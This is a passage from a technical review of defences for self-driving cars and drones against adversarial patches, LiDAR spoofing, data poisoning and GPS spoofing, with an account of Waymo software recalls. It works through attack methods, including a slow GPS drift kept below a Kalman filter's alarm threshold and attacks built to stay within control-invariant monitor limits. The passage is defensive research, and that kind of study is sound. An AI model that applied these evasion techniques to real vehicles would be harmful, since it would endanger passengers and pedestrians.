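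Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a car and pedestrian detector with either a pool of old patches or five-step PGD, then attacked each version with a new patch made against it. The attack cut the undefended detector's mAP from 27.6 to 1.0 percent. Training with old patches raised mAP under attack to 9.1 percent, and training with PGD raised it to 18.0 percent. Neither method reduced clean accuracy much. Training with old patches gave about half the improvement of PGD and took roughly as much compute as ordinary training.

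Cao and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they tested defences against MSF-ADV, their attack that alters an object's shape to hide it from both camera and LiDAR. The object was a bench, and the system under attack paired Apollo's LiDAR model with YOLO v3, a widely used camera detector. Adding attack examples to YOLO v3's training data cut the attack success rate to 69 percent. Adversarial training with two-step PGD left it at 95 percent, even after 900 passes through the data. The normal bench remained detectable in every scene with either defence.

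Cao and colleagues suggest that two steps were too few to produce effective objects during training. If so, the fixed examples were stronger than the two-step examples, even though they had been generated against an earlier version of the model. Rendering the object for both sensors made a longer search computationally demanding, so this experiment is a poor guide to what full adversarial training could do.

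The researchers retrained only the camera model, because Baidu doesn't release the training data for Apollo's own models. An attack succeeded only if both models missed the bench, so any improvement had to come from the camera model. Retraining the LiDAR model as well might have lowered the attack's success rate further.

Median smoothing, which blurs out small irregularities by replacing each value with the median of its neighbours, was the best input filter in the same study. It left attack success at 66 percent without reducing detection of the normal object. This doesn't show that filtering works better than retraining, because the filter test used a traffic cone and a different pair of models. Adaptive attacks are known to defeat this kind of filter, and Cao and colleagues did not try one.

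### A fusion detector trained against a rooftop object

Tu and colleagues got much better results with a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR features. Their attack was universal, meaning that the same rooftop object had to work on every car in a dataset, across many scenes. In recordings from a fleet of self-driving cars in North America, the attack succeeded on 49.8 percent of cars. It hid 43.2 percent of the cars that the detector had found before and created a false detection elsewhere in 11.8 percent of cases, with some attempts doing both.

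Adversarial training cut the attack's overall success rate to 15.0 percent and lowered average precision on unaltered scenes by only about half a point, from 84.6 percent. The researchers then added feature denoising, extra layers that smooth the features computed from the camera image. This cut the attack's success rate to 10.8 percent, with average precision at 84.0 percent. For comparison, objects with random shapes and colours succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against the undefended detector. Compressing the images as JPEG files, which takes little computation and removes fine detail, made almost no difference.

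With both defences, the share of hidden cars fell by 92 percent, from 43.2 to 3.6 percent, but false detections fell by only 36 percent, from 11.8 to 7.5 percent. Many of the false detections were far from the rooftop object.

Tu and colleagues trace these distant errors to the projection of laser points into the camera image, which can put surfaces far apart in space on neighbouring pixels. A laser point well behind the rooftop object can then pick up features from that object. Timing also contributes, because a rotating LiDAR records its points over a short period, while a camera captures its image almost at once. Adversarial training can make the features less misleading, but it does not correct pixels matched to the wrong laser points. For that, the researchers recommend fusion that takes better account of 3D geometry and timing.

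As in the DejaVu timing tests, a car whose bounding box was only slightly out of place counted as a miss, so the figures for hidden cars may overstate the danger. The objects were also only simulated, without reflections or shadows.

### Clean accuracy and a different attack

Tu and colleagues lost little accuracy on clean inputs, but others have lost more. The table gives the average precision that Pavlitskaya and colleagues measured for car-only versions of their detector. They attacked each version with newly made universal patches and with newly made universal noise that could change each pixel by up to 5/255.

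| Dataset | Trained against | No attack | New patch | New noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Nothing | 74.8% | 13.6% | 34.7% |
| KITTI | Patches | 66.5% | 52.2% | 24.5% |
| KITTI | Noise | 62.8% | 42.8% | 61.5% |
| nuScenes | Nothing | 73.2% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| nuScenes | Patches | 74.0% | 61.9% | 27.7% |
| nuScenes | Noise | 72.2% | 3.5% | 71.9% |

On KITTI, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 8 to 12 points, and training against noise twice as strong reduced it by almost 22. On nuScenes, clean accuracy rose or fell by about a point. One possible reason is that nuScenes supplied several times as many training sequences, which may have given the detector more strong cues to learn from. *IPG* (2025) kept half of the training data free of attacks to protect clean accuracy, but the adversarially trained detector still scored lower on clean images than the original.

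Each version did well against the attack it had trained on, but its performance against the other attack varied by dataset. Noise training tripled the score under a patch on KITTI but cut it from 6.2 to 3.5 percent on nuScenes. Patch training improved performance under noise on nuScenes and worsened it on KITTI. Testing on only one of these datasets could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

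Pavlitskaya and colleagues also made noise for one sequence of images, without requiring it to work on every scene. They used 1,000 steps instead of the five used in training, and the hardened model then detected nothing. With a patch made the same way, it still detected several cars. The noise result comes from a single sequence, and an attacker would need to alter the camera's data directly, since nobody can print new noise over a whole scene for each frame. But it shows that a five-step search had missed alterations within the limits the detector had trained on.

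### "Trained on attacks, therefore robust to attacks"

These results weaken the argument that a detector trained on attacks, including the worst ones, is therefore robust to attacks. That argument assumes that the training set covers what an attacker can do. Developers choose *S* partly to make searching it feasible, for example by assuming a square patch of a certain size or an object on a roof, but an attacker can use a larger patch, a projector or an object placed elsewhere.

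Adversarial training may not need to include every attack if it teaches the detector to rely on features that are hard to fake. The KITTI result supports this, since training on noise greatly improved resistance to patches. The nuScenes result is a strong counterexample. Tu and colleagues, whose own results were good, also warn that adversarial training may not protect against alterations it hasn't included.

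A wider range of training attacks helps. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch and used it to retrain three patch defences. These defences look for patches so that their effect can be removed or ignored, which differs from adversarially training the main detector. The researchers left two patch types, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, out of the training data. The table shows the average precision for detecting people after each defence.

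| Patch | Defence | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (in training data) | SAC | 51.8% | 71.6% |
| T-SEA (in training data) | Adyolo | 66.6% | 72.5% |
| T-SEA (in training data) | NAPGuard | 83.6% | 86.3% |
| AdvCloak (unseen) | SAC | 4.2% | 71.3% |
| AdvCloak (unseen) | Adyolo | 18.3% | 22.4% |
| AdvCloak (unseen) | NAPGuard | 52.2% | 73.2% |
| AdvTshirt (unseen) | SAC | 34.3% | 64.5% |
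| AdvTshirt (unseen) | Adyolo | 8.2% | 37.5% |
| AdvTshirt (unseen) | NAPGuard | 50.2% | 70.9% |

SAC improved greatly on AdvCloak, which shows that resistance can extend to patches outside the training data. Adyolo hardly improved on the same patch, although its original training alternated between making new patches and updating the model. NAPGuard scored highest of the three on every patch in the table, but after retraining it still scored 13 to 15 points lower on the unseen patches than on T-SEA.

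These patches were new to the defences, but their makers had not designed them to evade the retrained versions. In separate tests, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences, especially SAC. The figures for unseen patches are therefore better evidence of how the defences perform against an attacker who reuses an old design than against one who studies the defence.

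### Patches that work on unfamiliar detectors

Adversarial patches are becoming more effective against detectors other than the ones they were made for. Two recent studies tested patches in this black-box setting.

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), Cao, Zhang and colleagues (not the MSF-ADV team) made each patch using a single detector and low-resolution pictures of people. They counted an image as a success only if at least one person had no overlapping box at all, because mAP can fall to almost zero while boxes still cover part of every pedestrian, and a car would probably brake for those boxes. By this measure, they report success rates of up to 52 percent on other detectors and 54 percent on other datasets. Some pairings in their detailed results were higher, including a patch made using the SSD detector that worked in 86 percent of images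 on a small version of YOLO v3.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, made a patch using two detectors and tested it on a third. The third detector's mAP was 32 percent with this patch and 52 percent with a plain white one. The white patch is a useful comparison because covering part of an object makes it harder to detect even without an adversarial pattern.

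Both studies attacked standard detectors, so they don't measure how well adversarial training would protect against these patches. In principle it should work well, because a patch made for another detector can't do more harm than the worst possible patch of the same size and position, which is what the inner search looks for. The actual protection depends on whether the search comes close to that worst patch and whether the transferred patch fits the sizes and positions used in training. The new patches would be an easy way to test both.

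### LiDAR data that no longer contain the answer

Adversarial training assumes that an altered input still contains enough information to determine the right answer. This is usually true of faint noise in an image, because a person can still see a pedestrian in it. The assumption can fail when someone spoofs a LiDAR sensor.

Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, simulated spoofing in recorded drives from Waymo's public dataset and tested nine detectors. In one attack, they inserted laser points recorded from real vehicles, so the phantom had the right shape and density. They also removed the returns from behind it, which a solid car would have blocked. To reject such a phantom, a detector would have to learn the label "nothing" for points labeled "car" elsewhere in its training data. With enough such training, it might miss real cars.

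In the other attack, the researchers removed points within a chosen angle around a real vehicle. When they removed all the points in a sector 20 degrees wide, the five detectors that use a single frame missed the target 99 to 100 percent of the time. One of those five also uses a camera, whose images the attack did not alter. A LiDAR-only detector can't learn to find a car in a scan that contains no trace of it, so it would need another sensor or data from earlier scans.

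The same study suggests that ordinary training can make a detector easier to deceive. Developers often copy an object's laser points from one training scene and paste them into another to give the model more examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that this teaches detectors to accept objects that appear without a plausible physical context, as a spoofed car does.

Detectors that scored better on clean data tended to accept more phantoms. CenterPoint scored 65.7 on clean data and accepted 32 percent of phantoms in the hardest stationary-phantom test, while a detector that uses eight frames scored 74.4 and accepted 54 percent. But the higher-scoring detectors were better at finding vehicles with missing points, so neither group was more robust overall.

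The evidence that pasting causes the weakness is indirect. The researchers added a memory module that compares each scan with the model's prediction before objects are detected. The module improved accuracy on clean data but raised the success rate of phantom attacks by about 3 percentage points on average. They take this as a sign that the weakness comes from the training data and not from how detectors combine frames. A more direct test would be to train the same detector with and without pasted objects.

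*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that current LiDAR detectors are also fragile when someone shifts existing points, even on nearby objects. Training on Waymo's denser point clouds did not solve the problem, as those models were highly sensitive too. The study recommends including adversarial examples when training future models. That seems more promising for shifted points than for removed ones, because shifting leaves most of the object's shape in the data.

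### What a certificate adds

Testing can show that known attacks fail, but it can't rule out that a better attack would succeed. Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no alteration in *S* can change the model's answer for a given input.

The linear model shows how such a proof works. If a pedestrian's score is 1.0 and each pixel can change by at most 2/255, the score can fall by no more than 0.78, to 0.22. Within this limit, the score stays positive even if the attacker knows everything about the model. At 3/255, the score could fall by 1.18, so the proof fails. For a neural network, the calculation is much harder and can usually cover only small alterations.

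Cao and colleagues give an example from image classification in which the certificate covers a total change of 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A typical colour image for such a classifier is 224 pixels square and contains 150,528 values, so a total change of 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by only a third of one brightness step. A patch 71 pixels square that changes each of its values by half the brightness range has a total change of about 61, more than 120 times the limit. In 2021, Cao and colleagues described certificates for 3D objects and physical attacks as an open research problem.

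Some certificates cover patches by limiting their area instead of the size of the change. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which adapts robust image classifiers to detect objects that a patch is hiding. For each object it certifies, no patch within the stated limits can hide the object undetected. DetectorGuard lowers accuracy on clean inputs by less than 1 percent, but that figure doesn't measure how many objects it certifies.

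Zheng and colleagues compared the certified defences DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker with nine uncertified defences, which offer no proof of robustness. With one patch in the scene and YOLO v3 as the detector, average precision for people was 32 percent without a defence and about 69 percent with either certified defence. The best uncertified defence reached 87 percent. The comparison favours the uncertified defences because the patch was not designed to evade them. An adaptive attack could lower their scores, but it can't break a valid certificate unless it exceeds the limits the certificate assumes.

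The proof holds only up to an assumed number and size of patches, and an attacker on the road can use more patches or larger ones. ObjectSeeker checks possible patch locations exhaustively, and Zheng and colleagues report that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. A certificate for a camera image also does not protect against spoofed laser points.

### Whether developers use it

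Everyone who wrote the rooftop-object study worked at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the unit that had operated the test car in Tempe. A vehicle developer has therefore tried adversarial training on recordings from the kind of fleet it operated, though this does not show that the resulting detector was ever used to drive a car. The 2025 study of transferable patches has a lead author affiliated with a laboratory at the carmaker Changan, but it concerns attacks, not defences.

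A developer has a practical reason to hesitate, because any loss of clean accuracy affects every trip while attacks are presumably rare. Suppose adversarial training cuts attack success from 50 to 15 percent, as it did for Tu and colleagues, but raises the miss rate for ordinary hazards from 1.0 to 1.1 in 1,000. If *q* is the share of hazards that involve an attack, the training prevents more misses than it causes only when

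0.35*q* > 0.0001(1 − *q*)

The training prevents more misses than it causes only if attacks occur in more than about 1 in 3,500 hazards. At one in a million, it would cause about 285 extra misses for each one it prevented. This trade-off disappears if clean accuracy doesn't fall, as with the patch-trained detector on nuScenes. The main drawback would then be the extra computing during training, since adversarial training by itself doesn't add to the computing the detector does on the road.

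## Retraining on failures from fleets and simulation

Failure-driven retraining uses mistakes that a vehicle has made, on the road or in a simulator, whether or not an attacker caused them. Adversarial training instead searches for the most harmful input within set limits, even if no vehicle has encountered it.

If *D* is the ordinary training data and *F* is the set of collected failures, failure-driven retraining adjusts the model to reduce

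Σ<sub>*D*</sub> *L* + *w* Σ<sub>*F*</sub> *L*

where *L* is the error on each example and *w* is the extra weight given to a failure. Suppose a developer has 10 million ordinary clips and 1,000 failures. With *w* at 1, the failures make up 0.01 percent of the total weight and may hardly affect the model. With *w* at 100, they make up about 1 percent.

Too much weight can cause the opposite error. Suppose the weighted data include a person lying in the road 100 times as often as real traffic does. A model that matches its training data then overestimates the odds that a person is lying in the road about a hundredfold. If a shadow should get a 0.1 percent probability of being a person, the model gives it about 9 percent. The braking threshold in the earlier example was about 1 percent, so the car brakes hard for the shadow. Developers can correct the odds afterwards, but only if they know how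 over-represented each kind of scene is.

### From a trigger to a new release

A fleet records far too much data to upload, so each vehicle uses triggers, which are rules that decide which moments to save, such as hard braking. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said the company had written 221 triggers while developing its camera-only system. Some saved moments when a detection flickered on and off, and others when the camera and radar disagreed. A car without radar can't detect those disagreements, so removing radar took away one way of finding camera mistakes.

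A developer can also run a new model in shadow mode, in which it processes live data without controlling the car. The car uploads data from moments when the new model's output differs from what the driver or the current software did.

The next step is labelling, which software can do after the drive by using later frames to label earlier ones. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres a second misses a pedestrian 50 metres ahead and detects her two seconds later at 20 metres. The software can follow her track backwards and mark her position in the frames where the car missed her. If the car never detected her, there is no track to follow, and a person or a more accurate model has to find her.

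One clip is rarely enough to retrain a model, so engineers search for similar ones. A common method converts each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares two clips *a* and *b* by

similarity = *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|)

Clips with similar content should score close to 1. Mobileye has described searching its archive by text as well, for example for a tractor covered in snow.

After retraining, engineers test the model on the new failures and on older scenes, because it may have become worse at something it used to handle. Such a regression is easy to miss. Suppose a release raises the failure rate around school buses to 1 in 100 encounters. If the tests include 20 such encounters, the car has an 82 percent chance of passing all of them. The tests would need about 300 encounters to have a 95 percent chance of finding the fault.

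Waymo's 2025 account of its AI describes a retraining loop in which a model called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's data, Waymo generates better alternatives for training, and the company tests the retrained driver in simulation before release. In October 2025, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described a similar process in which Tesla collects unusual cases from customers' cars and replays old failures in a learned simulator to see what a new model would do.

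### Dangerous drivers in a simulator

Fleets record few serious crashes, so developers also create dangerous situations in simulation. In adversarial scenario generation, software makes another road user cut in, brake suddenly or run a red light. The vehicle under test still receives accurate sensor data.

A generator that searches only for crashes tends to produce unavoidable ones. Suppose another car cuts in at 15 metres a second ahead of a test vehicle travelling at 25. If the gap is 10 metres, the test vehicle can avoid a collision by braking immediately at 5 m/s². If the gap is 4 metres, it would have to brake at 12.5 m/s², which is more than tyres normally allow on a dry road. Training on the 4-metre case can't improve the vehicle's braking, though the vehicle might learn to leave more room beforehand.

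Closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), which Zhang, Peng and colleagues introduced in 2023, favours dangerous behaviour that is also plausible. It starts with a recorded traffic scene. A forecasting model proposes several paths for another vehicle and estimates how likely each one is. The software then uses the test vehicle's recent driving to estimate the chance that each path leads to a crash, and multiplies the two probabilities. The example below uses invented numbers.

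| Other car's behaviour | Probability | Chance of a crash | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues normally | 0.85 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Cuts in | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Brakes hard | 0.049 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Swerves head-on | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

CAT would choose the cut-in. If training then reduced the chance of a crash in that case to 0.1, the product would fall to 0.01, and CAT would choose hard braking next. The training is closed-loop because the scenes change as the driving improves.

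On recorded scenes held out from training, the CAT-trained driver was safer than drivers trained by other methods, both in the original traffic and in dangerous versions of it. A good score on scenes from the generator used in training is weaker evidence of safety than a good score on scenes from a different generator, because the driver may have learned patterns specific to the one it trained on.

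Mobileye has described another approach, in which many simulated road users learn to drive by interacting with one another. A planner takes positions and speeds as input, so the simulation doesn't need realistic images.

This kind of training could help a little against deception. A vehicle that has learned to slow down beside parked cars has more time to respond to a pedestrian it detects late, whatever the reason. The training would not help the vehicle detect the altered cone that both camera and LiDAR missed, because in these simulations the planner receives the position of every object.

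### Camera and LiDAR data from a world model

A simulator used to retrain perception has to produce the data that real sensors would record. One method reconstructs a real drive in 3D and renders it from a slightly different position. The rendering is faithful to the recording but can't easily show what the original sensors didn't capture, such as the far side of a parked van.

A world model is a neural network that simulates how a scene looks and changes over time. Waymo announced its own in February 2026, based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments. Waymo adapted it to produce matching camera and LiDAR data. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the weather, and the company's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. Nvidia supplies comparable tools to other developers. Its Cosmos models can turn a daytime scene into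 a night-time or snowy one without changing the layout.

Generated scenes come with labels because the engineer specifies what should be in them. But a label is wrong if the scene doesn't match the specification. If an engineer asks for a pedestrian behind a hedge and the generative model leaves her out, training on that scene teaches the detector to report people who aren't there.

Average scores can also hide a gap between simulated and real sensors, which a scene-by-scene comparison would show. Suppose a detector misses 50 pedestrians in 1,000 real scenes and 50 in simulated copies of the same scenes. The totals match, but if only 10 of the misses are the same, the simulator has reproduced a fifth of the real failures. Retraining on the other 40 simulated misses may fix problems that don't exist on the road.

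Developers can make that comparison only for scenes that someone has recorded, so the simulator is hardest to check on unrecorded scenes, where they need it most. This is a particular problem for attacks, because a world model trained on ordinary driving has learned only how laser points look without interference. It has no basis for showing what a spoofed LiDAR would record unless developers add measurements of real spoofing.

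### A release that made cars pass school buses

Waymo's software recalls are the best public evidence of how well one developer corrects failures after release. Waymo owns the cars and can update them remotely, so a recall doesn't have to involve a trip to a garage. The table covers four recalls.

| Recall | Failure | Vehicles | Fix | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still loading or unloading | 3,067 | Software update in November 2025 | More incidents; under review by NHTSA |
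| May 2026 | Slowed for a flooded road but didn't stop | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final fix pending | Service paused in two states that month |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | Software update in June 2026 | More incidents in October and November |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended; final fix pending | Too early to tell |

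The school bus failure was a regression. Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature did not cause this failure until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software could then treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out. A test of the new prediction method alone could have missed this, because the fault arose from the method's interaction with the older feature.

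According to the filing, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known incident on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent out an urgent update between 5 and 17 November. By then, police or other authorities had issued 12 citations, but there had been no collisions. The update stopped the software from giving the older feature priority over remaining stopped. Waymo might have retrained a model, changed a rule or done both, but the filing does not mention retraining.

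The Austin school district documented 19 violations. The Robot Report notes that the district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the update meant to fix the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

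That finding is less conclusive because the periods before and after the fix differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the review opened almost a year after the fix. Even excluding the summer holidays, the later period is more than four times as long, so most incidents would have come after the update even if the monthly rate had fallen by three-quarters. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. Still, the later incidents show that the update did not end the problem, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to identify their causes.

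At least one later incident had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. Retraining the car to recognize buses might reduce such queries, but the developer would also need to reduce the assistants' errors. If the company used the assistants' answers as training labels without checking them, this one would train the model on a false label.

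### Construction zones and flooded roads

The construction-zone failures recurred before Waymo filed a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane.

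According to the filing, some cars in the May incidents may have failed to recognize the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Training on more pictures of cones could improve recognition, but a car that recognizes the cones and drives between them anyway has a planning problem. The June update addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Improving recognition probably involved some retraining, though the filing doesn't mention it. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote assistants a larger role.

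Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, despite the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

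It is unclear whether the June update reduced the rate of these failures, because neither the filing nor these reports give the number of closures Waymo's cars handled correctly. The later incidents may also have involved layouts that the update didn't cover. Either way, the fix did not work reliably at the closures the cars met that autumn.

In the flooding case, on 20 April, the perception system of a car with nobody inside detected water that might be too deep on a 40 mph road, but the car only slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes only an interim remedy, which used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads likely to flood. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions were too narrow.

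Restrictions like these are faster than retraining, because a developer can apply them the same day. But they reduce the number of new examples the fleet collects. A car that avoids flooded roads provides no data on how to handle them, so the developer has to rely on test tracks, simulation or cars with a human driver. Waymo, for example, continues testing on California freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

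Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the one for closed lanes, after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished the update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Training the car to recognize more hand signals might not prevent such a failure, because the car also has to retain an instruction after the person who gave it is out of sight.

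### Failures that never reach the training data

The school bus incidents happened often enough for Waymo to notice an increase. Attacks are probably much rarer. A fleet of 3,000 cars that drives 450,000 miles a day and encounters an attack once in 100 million miles would encounter one about every 222 days. If the triggers save one in ten of these attacks, the developer would get one example about every six years.

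Even a good archive of past attacks would give a fleet limited protection. The archive is a fixed set, like the old patches that Pavlitskaya and colleagues used for training, and attackers can design new ones that aren't in it.

An undetected failure may not trigger an upload. If a camera and a LiDAR both miss an altered cone in the next lane, the car drives past normally, with no hard braking and no disagreement between sensors. The school bus failures had a similar problem, since a car is unlikely to flag driving on as a mistake when its software has determined that it should move out of the way. Outside evidence can fill some of these gaps. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and reports from police, schools and passengers can lead engineers to data that the upload triggers did not save.

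Developers can also upload a small random sample of ordinary driving and have people or slower, more accurate models check it. This finds common mistakes that the triggers overlook, but very few rare ones. In the example above, a sample covering 1 percent of driving would include an attack about once every 60 years.

Collecting data from public roads also lets outsiders influence that data. In a poisoning attack, someone adds misleading examples to the training data so that the model makes a particular mistake. The extra weight on failures makes this easier. With *w* at 100, 50 poisoned clips count as much as 5,000 ordinary ones, and if the developer has only 1,000 clips of failures, those 50 make up 5 percent of them.

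Requiring examples from many places and dates makes it harder for one person to supply a large share of them, and a second check of the labels can catch both accidental and deliberate errors. The regression tests need separate protection, because if poisoned clips enter both the training data and the tests, a model that has learned the attacker's mistake will pass.

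## Drones, robot arms and other robots

The test SUV in Tempe carried 20 cameras, radars and LiDARs. A small drone may have only a satellite receiver, a set of inertial sensors and one or two cameras, because extra weight shortens its flight. It also has much less computing power. BEVFusion ran on a desktop graphics card, while the flight controller of one research drone had a 180 MHz processor and about 260 kilobytes of memory.

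Robots also differ in what they can do when something goes wrong. A robot arm or a warehouse cart can usually stop, so a false alarm delays work by only a few seconds. A drone that switches off its motors 30 metres up hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at roughly 24 metres a second. To hover or land safely, it needs a usable estimate of its own motion, which may come from the same sensor that set off the alarm.

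### How a drone estimates its position

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation many times a second. The software adds up the acceleration to get speed and the speed to get position, so small errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. With an error of 0.05 m/s², the position is 2.5 metres off after 10 seconds and 90 metres off after a minute.

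A GPS or other satellite navigation receiver is often a few metres off, but its error doesn't build up in this way. However, civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so a receiver can lock onto stronger false ones. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016.

A downward-facing camera can measure a drone's speed from its height and how fast the ground moves through the image. If the ground directly below moves at 0.2 radians a second and the drone is 10 metres up, its speed is 0.2 × 10 = 2 metres a second. A 10 percent error in height causes a 10 percent error in speed. Darkness, still water or fresh snow gives the camera few features to track. The camera and the inertial sensors are also open to attack. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, cite earlier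 attacks that disturbed drones' gyroscopes with sound and their cameras with lasers.

A Kalman filter usually combines these sources. As in object tracking, it makes a prediction, here from the inertial data, and moves it part of the way towards each satellite reading. The gain is the fraction of the distance that the prediction moves.

### A drift too slow to raise the alarm

The filter can also use the gap between the predicted and measured positions to detect false signals. If a hovering drone's filter raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 3 metres, a false signal that suddenly puts the drone 30 metres away sets it off at once.

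Now suppose the false position drifts away by 0.1 metres per step. At each step the filter closes 20 percent of the gap *r* and the drift adds another 0.1 metres:

*r*<sub>next</sub> = 0.8*r* + 0.1

The gap is 0.1 metres at first, then 0.18, then 0.24. It levels off at 0.5 metres, a sixth of the alarm threshold, because 20 percent of the gap then equals the drift. After 300 steps, or half a minute at ten readings a second, the false position is 30 metres from the true one and the estimate is off by 29.6 metres. A drone that corrects its course to hold its estimated position steady will have flown about 30 metres in the opposite direction.

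The steady gap is the drift per step divided by the gain, so giving satellite readings more weight shrinks the gap and makes the drift harder to detect. With a gain of 0.5, the gap would be only 0.2 metres. A lower gain would widen the gap, but the estimate would then depend more on the inertial sensors, whose errors build up.

Lowering the threshold below 0.5 metres would catch this drift. But genuine satellite readings can jump by more than that, for example when signals reflect off a building, so the alarm would go off constantly in a city.

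### The same weakness in a car's localization

A road vehicle that also matches LiDAR scans to a detailed map should be harder to mislead, because the map match corrects its position estimate. Shen and colleagues tested this on the localization software in Baidu's Apollo, which combines GPS, inertial sensors and LiDAR in a Kalman filter. Of the 18 localization papers they surveyed from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, 14 also used a Kalman filter.

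The filter checks each new position reading with a chi-squared test, which divides the squared gap between the measured and predicted positions by the expected variance. A result above 3.841, the usual threshold, marks the reading as an outlier. For a position along one axis, this means a gap of more than 1.96 standard deviations.

Fusion helped most of the time. Even when Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false signals, 71 percent of the results shifted the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres. It takes a shift of more than 90 centimetres to send a vehicle off the road, and 2.4 metres to send it into the opposite lane.

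In the remaining cases, the error could grow exponentially instead of steadily as in the drone example. This happened when sensor noise and errors in the algorithms had made the filter's estimate relatively uncertain. The filter then gave new readings more weight, so the false GPS position pulled the estimate far from the truth and the correct LiDAR position looked like the outlier. If the estimate is 1 metre off and the expected standard deviation of the gap is 0.3 metres, the test value for a correct LiDAR reading is (1/0.3)², or about 11, and the filter may discard it. The test compares each sensor with the estimate and not with the other sensors, so once the estimate is wrong, it can accept the false reading and reject the correct one.

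On six recorded drives, attacks lasting up to two minutes shifted the estimate enough that the car would leave the road in at least 97 percent of attempts and reach the wrong side in at least 91.3 percent. Successful attacks took under 35 seconds on average. These rates use the best attack settings for each drive. When the attacker had to work out the settings beforehand, the average rates were 84.2 and 80.7 percent. The researchers altered recorded data and did not spoof a moving car, but accounting for the car's steering response and imprecise spoofing changed the success rates by less than 4 percent.

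Good obstacle detection would not necessarily prevent such a crash. Shen and colleagues point out that the perception software in these driving systems detects obstacles but relies on localization to determine whether the car is still in its lane.

### Control invariants and SAVIOR

A monitor can also compare sensor readings with the commands sent to the motors. If two rotors on one side of a drone speed up, the drone rolls by a predictable amount. This kind of relation between commands and motion is called a control invariant. To derive one, engineers start with the general equations of motion for a type of vehicle, then use recorded flights to estimate the constants for a particular model. During flight, the monitor adds up the gap between predicted and measured motion over a window of a few seconds and raises an alarm if the total is too high. The total resets to zero for the next window.

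In the method's original tests, on drones and small ground rovers, the monitor detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. It took 0.6 seconds to detect false GPS data on a rover and 1.1 seconds to detect a corrupted control setting on a drone. There were no false alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle, but by the rule used earlier for redundant sensors, this only shows that false alarms would occur in fewer than about 15 percent of missions. Another limitation is that most of the attacks were abrupt, and the attackers did not know the vehicle's planned route.

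Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, designed attacks that keep errors within the limits such monitors allow. The monitors failed to detect these attacks on simulated vehicles and on a real drone and rover, and the attacks could make a vehicle crash or miss its target by a wide margin. Resetting the error total after each window makes such attacks easier, because a small error that stays below the threshold in one window does not carry over to the next.

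SAVIOR keeps a running total instead. After each reading, the total *S* changes to

*S*<sub>next</sub> = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *b*)

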